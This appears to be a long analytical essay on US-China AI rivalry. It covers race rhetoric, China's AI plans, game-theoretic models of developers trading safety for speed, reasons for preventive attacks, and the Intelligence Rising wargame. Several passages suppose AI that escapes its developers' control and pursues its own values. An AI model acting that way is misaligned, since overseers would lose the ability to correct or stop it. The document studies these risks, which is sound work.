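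| Support for a strike (percent) | Target is not a democracy | Target is a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| United States | 53 | 42 | 11 |

The target's form of government clearly affected support for a strike, but power mattered too, since about four in ten Americans would have supported bombing a fellow democracy to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Further questions suggested that government mattered because respondents thought a democracy was less of a threat and that attacking one was more immoral. Whether the target was a democracy made little difference to how costly they thought a strike would be or whether they expected it to succeed.

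Part of the effect may have nothing to do with values. Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey pointed out in 2018 that people who read that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about other things, such as where it is. A respondent who hears "not a democracy" may picture Iran and react to decades of news about it.

Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran a similar experiment in China, published in 2018, and found that Chinese respondents were also less willing to use force against a democracy. This result may still fit the idea that similarity keeps the peace. China isn't a democracy, but Wenfang Tang found that many Chinese people think it is one, so the respondents may have seen the democratic target as a country like their own.

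None of these respondents had the power to order an attack, and the target did not have an army the size of China's. Leaders also know far more about an actual rival than its form of government. But the experiments suggest that a president who wanted to strike a rival's AI facilities would win support more easily if the rival were a dictatorship.

### Who says there is a race

With AI, people also disagree about whether the race exists. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that only American companies are racing. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and many in Silicon Valley expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Ó hÉigeartaigh says China puts long-term development first. He has called the idea of a race to lasting dominance a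 "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. He accepts that AI might one day give the leader a lasting advantage, but he objects to Americans assuming that Beijing is trying to get there first.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how this idea spread. American alarm began in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

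Opponents of safety rules later used the same argument. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful AI models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centers, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data.

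People have also used the same premise to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden's officials mostly agreed with Anthropic, and Trump's with Nvidia. Since the premise can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it can't be the main reason for choosing one over the other. Each company favored the policy that suited its business or its fears.

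However, a claim that helps a lobbyist can still be true. Some of the people who warn about China, including researchers with no commercial interest, clearly believe what they say. The article also discloses that its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the think-tank work behind Biden's chip controls.

### What senators heard

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines the argument in Congress. Leach sorted short statements from six hearings, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony, into themes. Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits and cannot be stopped. They also tied AI to American values, which Leach calls "AI nationalism".

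The head of a company that detects deepfakes cautioned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

Coons had a point, because Chinese law does require AI to uphold the Party's values. The study shows that witnesses and senators used similar language, but not that the senators got their ideas from the witnesses. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each theme came up. The hearings also did not turn the subcommittee against regulation. In September 2023 its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI that most companies would have found far stricter than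 anything Congress has passed.

### China's plans and money

The best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese policy. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about getting AI into ordinary industries. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, estimates that perhaps one or two Chinese labs share Silicon Valley's outlook. He also estimates that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year and China $50 billion to $80 billion.

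Chinese companies' own statements give a different impression. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI. This makes the Chinese effort look smaller than a comparison using Alibaba's planned spending would.

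The Chinese state also set up a 344-billion-yuan fund for its chip industry in 2024 and a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI in 2025, together worth about $55 billion. Neither fund is a superintelligence programme, but better chips would make one possible.

China's low spending is also ambiguous evidence of what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI through industry suits a country with few advanced chips. A government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't buy the chips might act much the same way. China's aims would be clearer if it had plenty of chips and had to choose how to use them.

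Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese government has not organized a race to superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because American companies feel pressure from a close competitor whatever its government intends, and Chinese leaders could change their minds if they came to believe that Washington was close to superintelligence.

### Words that matter even if nobody means them

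Talk of an AI race can do harm even when it is insincere. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out that Americans often justify beating China by assuming that the United States would give AI better values. They argue that this belief, correct or not, could contribute to an arms race, make governments less willing to cooperate and tempt developers to skip safety precautions.

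Describing the race as a conflict of values can escalate it by making compromise look like betrayal. Two governments arguing about how many chips to trade can settle on a number in between, but if one has told its voters that the other is evil, any concession looks like complicity. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI safety with two Chinese scientists in 2026, critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a group that Meta funds said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the rhetoric of an AI arms race with older anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations", both of which leave little room for negotiation.

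Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", came out in July 2025 while experts were meeting in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people arguing for safeguards in China.

Trump is a strong counterexample. The HKS Student Policy Review's *The Next Phase of the U.S.-China Cold War Is About Power* quotes him calling Xi "one of the smartest people in the world". A president who doesn't talk much about democracy can meet Xi warmly, as Trump did in Shenzhen, without seeming to abandon a principle. Realists would still expect the chip rule that preceded the meeting. Moral language seems to constrain politicians who have used it for years, but a new leader can drop it quickly.

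### How race talk weakens regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines the effect on domestic rules. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". As he analyzes it, the idea makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
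3. Being first makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of hurried and poorly supervised AI.

He rejects all three. His evidence on the first point dates from early 2025, but it has held up. In late 2026, Chinese models were still only about three months behind, despite years of chip controls. Efficient new methods, published models and researchers who change jobs all help followers catch up. On the second point, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. China offers some support. Graylin says it regulates AI more than Europe does and has checked hundreds of models before release, yet it has stayed close to the frontier. But much of that checking concerns political content, and a long safety test might delay a company more than a censorship test does.

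Abiri thinks deregulation makes a country less safe at every stage: at first from cyberattacks and mass disinformation, later from biological weapons, and finally from AI that nobody can control. A rival would gain many of the same capabilities within months anyway, so in his view the country accepts permanent risks for a temporary lead.

A believer in the dominance doctrine would dispute the first step of Abiri's argument, because a sudden takeoff could make even a short lead decisive. The argument is therefore much stronger if progress stays gradual. But rapid self-improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and Abiri can fairly reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control.

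Appeals to the AI race have a mixed record of defeating regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he publicly objected that it covered only the largest models, and he signed SB 53 a year later. The Senate let states keep enforcing AI laws even though Republicans had argued that state rules would help China win. The argument has worked better with presidents. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he dismissed its safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership.

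### Race talk in Beijing

Chinese leaders also use the language of competition, though less often, which counts against the claim that only Americans talk about a race. Abiri quotes Xi telling a Politburo meeting in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In the Party's main newspaper, Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, has described AI as the "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.

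Beijing's moral language is mostly about equality between states. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and forming exclusive clubs. Later that year, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. Many poorer countries sincerely want that right. The principle also suits China as it faces American chip controls, just as the kind of freedom American companies favor spares them regulation. Abiri notes that Beijing endorses general principles of responsible AI while warning against any framework that might contain China's progress.

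The link to weaker regulation also appears in China, in a milder form. Regulators softened the 2023 measures on generative AI before they took effect but kept the political controls. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes the result as a technological security dilemma. American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances strengthen the case in Washington for more restrictions. Paraná's quoted examples of race talk come from OpenAI, though Xi's order to take the high ground would have fitted the argument equally well.

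## How hostility between rivals changes the risks they take

A government that fears its rival's victory may take risks it would otherwise refuse. Rendall and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of their own AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Physicists working on the American atomic bomb faced a similar choice in 1942, when some feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean and end life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes the first reaction of Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". Compton later decided to stop only if the chance of this happening was more than about three in a million, and the project went ahead.

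Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races like this. The models can show how much more risk rivals would take if they were more hostile, but not how hostile the United States and China are.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Most later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is:

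- 1 if it wins safely;
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skimping on safety gains little.

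Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

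In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its safety, so the gain and the cost must be equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

This holds when *μ* is below *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety, *s* = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

For two teams with *μ* = 1, the risk is 50 percent when enmity (*e*) is 1 and zero when it is 0.5. With *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 75 percent at *e* = 1 and 50 percent at *e* = 0.5. Halving enmity therefore removes all of the risk in the first case but only a third of it in the second. With five teams instead of two, the risk at *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 is 60 percent rather than zero. The number of teams is relevant to AI because several companies in each country are competing.

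Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's safe victory. Some people have held such views, as the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" suggests.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard would have to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard is indifferent between the two when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would reduce its own safety enough to overtake it.

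With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity level *e* of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent. At *e* = 0.5, it can maintain 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity above zero leads them to take no precautions.

The table gives the average risk across all of two teams' possible capabilities, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. It includes an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability.

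| *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that don't know how far apart they are have to choose one level of safety for every possible gap. In many cases the gap would be too large for a small cut in safety to change the winner, so they have little reason to make one. Teams that know the gap have more reason to cut safety when they are close, because a small cut could decide the race. They can be more careful when they are far apart, but in this model that doesn't make up for the extra danger of the close races.

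### When information makes a race safer

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high *m* even a tiny lead is almost sure to win. In an example with enmity of 0.9, the race was more dangerous when both states' capabilities were public than when each knew only its own, but only if *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, public information was safer.

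The missile race of the 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's strength can be dangerous. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, when it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. But accurate information can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the Soviets were ahead in space, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had given low priority.

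Rivals can also use information to respond to each other, which they can't do in a model where everyone chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, with a risk of disaster that grows as their AI gets further ahead of safety research. The companies race if the danger is low and slow down to let safety research catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Governments can change course over several years, so this model is probably a better guide to the effect of secrecy than one with a single choice.

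The model also complicates the link between hostility and risk. Each company's progress reduces the other's profit, and the larger this harm is, the less the two gain when both race. Harm from a rival's progress can therefore give both companies a reason to slow down.

The models differ on whether a race becomes safer when the laggard catches up. In the 2013 model, a smaller gap is always more dangerous when both sides know their positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches the opposite result for very hostile rivals. A capable laggard gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. A moderately hostile laggard waits instead. Chinese companies are about three months behind, so China is plausibly a capable laggard. If its government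 is also very hostile, American chip controls that keep China slightly behind could increase the danger.

### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice for two states. Each can race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and losing control harms both states by *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *C* can be greater than 1.

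The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states and on *σ*, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, *σ* works more like luck, since a higher *σ* makes a given lead less decisive.

| Situation | Result | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Losing to the rival seems worse than the added risk of disaster |
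| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure that the other would |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is comfortably ahead, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Disaster would be so costly that racing isn't worthwhile |

Trust is the same problem as Jervis's Stag Hunt. Subversion requires a capability gap, so it doesn't occur between evenly matched states. For such states, with *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for *C*:

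| Winner's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, so that *C* = 1. If the winner's advantage, *W*, is 1, they are certain to race. If *W* falls to 0.7, they can avoid a race by both pausing, provided that they trust each other.

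A lower *W* also helps when one state is ahead. If the leader would have an 88 percent chance of beating an equally careful rival, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6 at *W* = 1, and between about 0.6 and 2.2 at *W* = 0.7. Both states pause when *C* is above those ranges.

Converting these payoffs to the scale of the 2013 model, where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, makes enmity equal to *W*/(1 + *C*). For the evenly matched states in the table, a mutual pause is stable when enmity is below about 0.39. When enmity is below about 0.10, each state would pause even if its rival raced. A government that detests its rival's values could therefore still pause if it feared losing control enough.

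Roussel and colleagues believe that this fear is growing. Their evidence includes warnings from researchers, international safety summits and President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the head of Anthropic, by contrast, called for slower development in September 2026, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. Two of the seven people who wrote the Roussel paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. The 15 percent risk is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers.

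By contrast, Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either state once a race is under way. If each state expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI soon, and the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys it, waiting makes neither state safer. The expected harm is the same whether a state waits or deploys, so only the benefit of being first affects its choice.

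Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan about whether restraint by one state can lead to restraint by the other. They assume that a mutual pause is possible, while Tan starts from a race in which the rival is already accelerating. But they agree with Tan about the winner's advantage. In Tan's model, sharing enough of the prize with the loser removes the incentive to deploy too early.

### Rivals who care differently about winning

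In the models so far, both sides have the same enmity or winner's advantage, but one government may fear losing much more than the other. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. A player who is more careful than its rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all players choose the same level of risk, even if some care much less about winning.

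In the safest equilibrium, that level depends on the player who values winning most. The table shows the risk for two players in Polborn's worked example, which assumes risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen.

| Value of winning to the keenest player, compared with the cost of catastrophe | How decisive technical strength is | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3 | 7% |
| Equal | 3 | 33% |
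| One tenth | 30 | 42% |

Players can be reckless without being hostile to each other. If a small technical advantage is likely to decide the contest, players who barely care about winning can take more risk than players who care ten times as much.

Polborn's result also means that averaging American and Chinese hostility would be misleading, because in this model the more fearful government would set the level of risk for both. Fear of ideological subversion is probably stronger in Beijing than in Washington. But if taking more risk also costs money, players who value winning much less may hold back. This exception could well apply to frontier AI, which is extremely expensive.

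Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. A difference in political systems could then increase the risk even without hatred. But it is far from clear that China is less careful about AI than the United States, since its rules are in many ways stricter than American federal ones.

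Companies with similar values can also race dangerously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this transition takes 18 months when the companies race, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interests, it takes 69 months, and the risk is about 4 percent.

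The extra risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership and from each company's failure to count the danger it creates for the others. Gan attributes an average of 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures are illustrative, since the 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the companies in the model have no ideological differences, so American and Chinese developers would still have a strong reason to race if their countries agreed about everything.

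### Whether enmity measures values

Enmity measures how bad it would be to lose, and a clash of values is only one reason losing might be bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish enmity that comes from an existing rivalry from enmity that comes from the military importance of the technology. They think a state would be unlikely to cut many corners on a new fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do it little harm. They also presume that the United States would have taken less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. But Britain was an ally as well as a democracy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shared values from the effect of having less to fear militarily.

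The end of the bomb project is a better test of whether hostility makes rivals take more risks. Hatred of the Nazis helped to start the race, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose, according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The risk-taking continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first nuclear test took place that July.

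The winner's advantage, *W*, is just as broad. According to Roussel and colleagues, it covers hostility, benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a victory brings military power. If Chinese AI discovered a cancer drug that Americans could buy, *W* would be lower, even if Americans disliked the Chinese government as much as before. Credible treaty guarantees could also lower *W*. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

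*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures hostility differently, with a "rivalry coefficient" *ψ*. A state's security is its own capability minus *ψ* times its opponent's. With a higher *ψ*, the opponent's progress reduces a state's security more, but the state gains the same amount from its own progress. In this formula, a state that slows down therefore loses the same amount of security however hostile it is to its rival.

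Nobody has measured enmity or the winner's advantage for the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues plotted enmity at 1 and 0.5, Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly used 0.9, and Roussel and colleagues set *W* at 1 and 0.7, all to illustrate how their models work.

Small changes in how much a state values winning can greatly change the odds it will accept. In *Part III* of a series on monitoring AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model whether a state would break an AI agreement. They assume that an unrestricted race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, a state breaks the agreement only if doing so gives it a better than 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

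Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, which amounts to setting enmity at 1. They concede that this is unrealistic, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Enmity could be far lower. If the atomic bomb raised the chance of beating Germany by 10 percentage points, Compton's limit of three in a million implies enmity of about 0.00003, even towards the Nazis. However, Polborn calls the precision of the physicists' risk estimate "pure fantasy", and Compton was a scientist rather than a head of government.

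The surveys of public opinion don't measure how much either government would sacrifice to avoid losing. Asking senior officials in both countries what risk of disaster they would accept to prevent the other from winning would be a better measure, though few would answer honestly. Even with good answers, these models would cover only part of the danger, because they don't allow a losing state to attack the leading one.

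## How fear of a rival's values could lead to an attack

A state that is losing an AI race can cut corners, accept defeat or try to stop the winner by force. The last option would be a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker, or at its rival's mercy, later. Israel made one in 1981, when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. In an AI race, the target might have done nothing more aggressive than train a model.

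### Four beliefs behind an attack

Such an attack would make sense to a government that believed four things:

1. Its rival will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The rival would use that advantage to impose its own values for good.
3. No promise by the rival to hold back is worth anything.
4. Attacking now costs less than waiting.

Power matters to all four beliefs, and values matter mainly to the second and third.

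| Belief | What depends on power | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Chips, software, and whether AI can defeat nuclear weapons | Almost nothing |
| Permanent imposition | Whether lasting control is possible | Whether the rival would want it, and how bad life under it would be |
| Worthless promises | Nobody could punish the winner for breaking its word | How sincere the rival seems |
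| Attack is cheaper | The chance of success and the strength of the response | How much the attacker would give up to avoid the rival's rule |

A rough calculation shows how the beliefs combine. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, *q* the chance that it would then impose its will, and *H* the harm this would do. Let *r* be the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and *K* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

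*p* × *q* × *r* × *H* > *K*.

Suppose *H* is 100, and *p* and *r* are both one half. A government that is 90 percent sure the rival would impose its will should accept a loss of up to 22.5 to prevent it, while one that is 10 percent sure should accept at most 2.5. If the loss from attacking lies between those figures, whether the government attacks depends on its opinion of its rival.

If an attack carries a 40 percent chance of a nuclear war as bad as domination, *K* is 40. Distrust alone can no longer justify attacking, because even if the government is certain that its rival is hostile, the benefit of attacking is only 25. The government would attack only if it thought foreign rule was far worse than nuclear war. If *H* is 200, for example, the benefit under certainty rises to 50, which exceeds *K*.

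Values can therefore change the decision only when the costs don't already settle it or when a government abhors its rival's system. Realists would add that *q* is high for any great power with a decisive advantage, whatever its beliefs.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

A state with far better AI would still have to survive its rival's nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a lead is decisive only if it reduces the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leading state can accept, which would take several demanding technical advances at once. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. Whether AI would change the nuclear balance in this way is a central question in *The Artificial General Intelligence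 Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

A government might attack to prevent an advantage its rival was never going to gain, so its beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep their progress secret from Chinese spies. Chinese leaders would then know fairly accurately how capable American AI was. But IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

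Such skepticism makes war less likely, since a government has no reason to bomb a project it expects to fail. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about policymakers in general, who may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Skeptics would then have to change their minds quickly, with little time to consider alternatives to force.

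### Value lock-in

Conquerors have rarely fixed a people's values for long, because rulers die, their heirs disagree, soldiers refuse orders and foreign governments help rebels. In value lock-in, one side's values are fixed for a very long time because its AI gives it lasting control. An AI could keep applying a founder's instructions after the founder's death, AI police and soldiers might never mutiny, and a state with a decisive advantage would have no foreign rivals left to help its opponents.

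Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that superintelligence could allow totalitarian rule to endure, and argued that the United States should race to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, given how such AI could coerce and manipulate people, but add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power in the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise lists damage to liberal democracy among the three main risks of an American race to superintelligence. Any values that AI locked in would be those of whoever controlled it, which could be a small group that most of their country's citizens opposed.

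Lock-in also requires an AI that obeys the winner. If the winner loses control of its AI, nobody's values prevail, except perhaps the AI's own. A government that fears its rival's permanent rule is therefore assuming that the rival will both build an extraordinarily powerful AI and learn to control it.

The prospect of permanent defeat could push a state toward attack even without a clash of values. A state has less reason to attack if it expects to recover from defeat, as West Germany and Japan did under American occupation and alliance after 1945. If it expects defeat to be permanent, even a small chance of losing may seem to justify a large risk. Differences in values add to the fear, because the loser would live under rules that it considers wrong and could never change.

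### Why promises are hard to believe

The United States could promise not to use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence. Patell and Guest, who study such promises, give two reasons why the Chinese government might not believe it.

One obstacle to credible promises between rivals is the "power shift problem". A promise is credible if a country would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But a country with a decisive advantage could gain enormously by breaking its promises, and others would be unable to punish it. An aggressive government could behave well for years, then break its word once it was strong enough. Its earlier behavior would reveal very little about its intentions, because a peaceful government would have behaved the same way. Domestic opinion might not restrain a government either. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign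 adversary, especially if the United States seems to benefit.

The "type shift problem" limits how much shared values could help. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, the next one might want different things, and overwhelming power might change any president's preferences. A state would have to trust people who are not yet in office and who would hold more power than anyone has ever had.

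The first problem comes almost entirely from power. Even two governments with identical political systems would have the same trouble making a binding promise once one of them could no longer be stopped. The second problem depends partly on values, because people tend to expect worse from future leaders of a system they already distrust.

Companies build the most advanced AI in the United States, so Washington might say that it has no plans to use their models against anyone. That seems unlikely to reassure Chinese military researchers. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, these researchers saw an extension of American state power when DeepMind, a Google company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

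Even an imperfect promise can prevent a war. Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use that advantage to destroy China's independence. If Beijing gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is one in eight. A modest improvement in trust might then make an attack seem foolish. A promise may also need to last only until the weaker state catches up.

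### Runners-up who attacked in *Intelligence Rising*

Most of the evidence that people might act on a fear of lock-in comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to pursue. It can also build up military, diplomatic and cyber power, and keep its actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Towards the end, a team may be able to deploy "radically transformative AI", which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

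*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Its findings come from three people who ran the games. Each answered the same three questions in writing, and the three then sorted the answers into themes with the help of a researcher who had not run any of the games.

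In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. For example, China and Tencent might launch a cyber operation against Alphabet's research. Some conflicts also involved troops or autonomous weapons, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI in a hurry.

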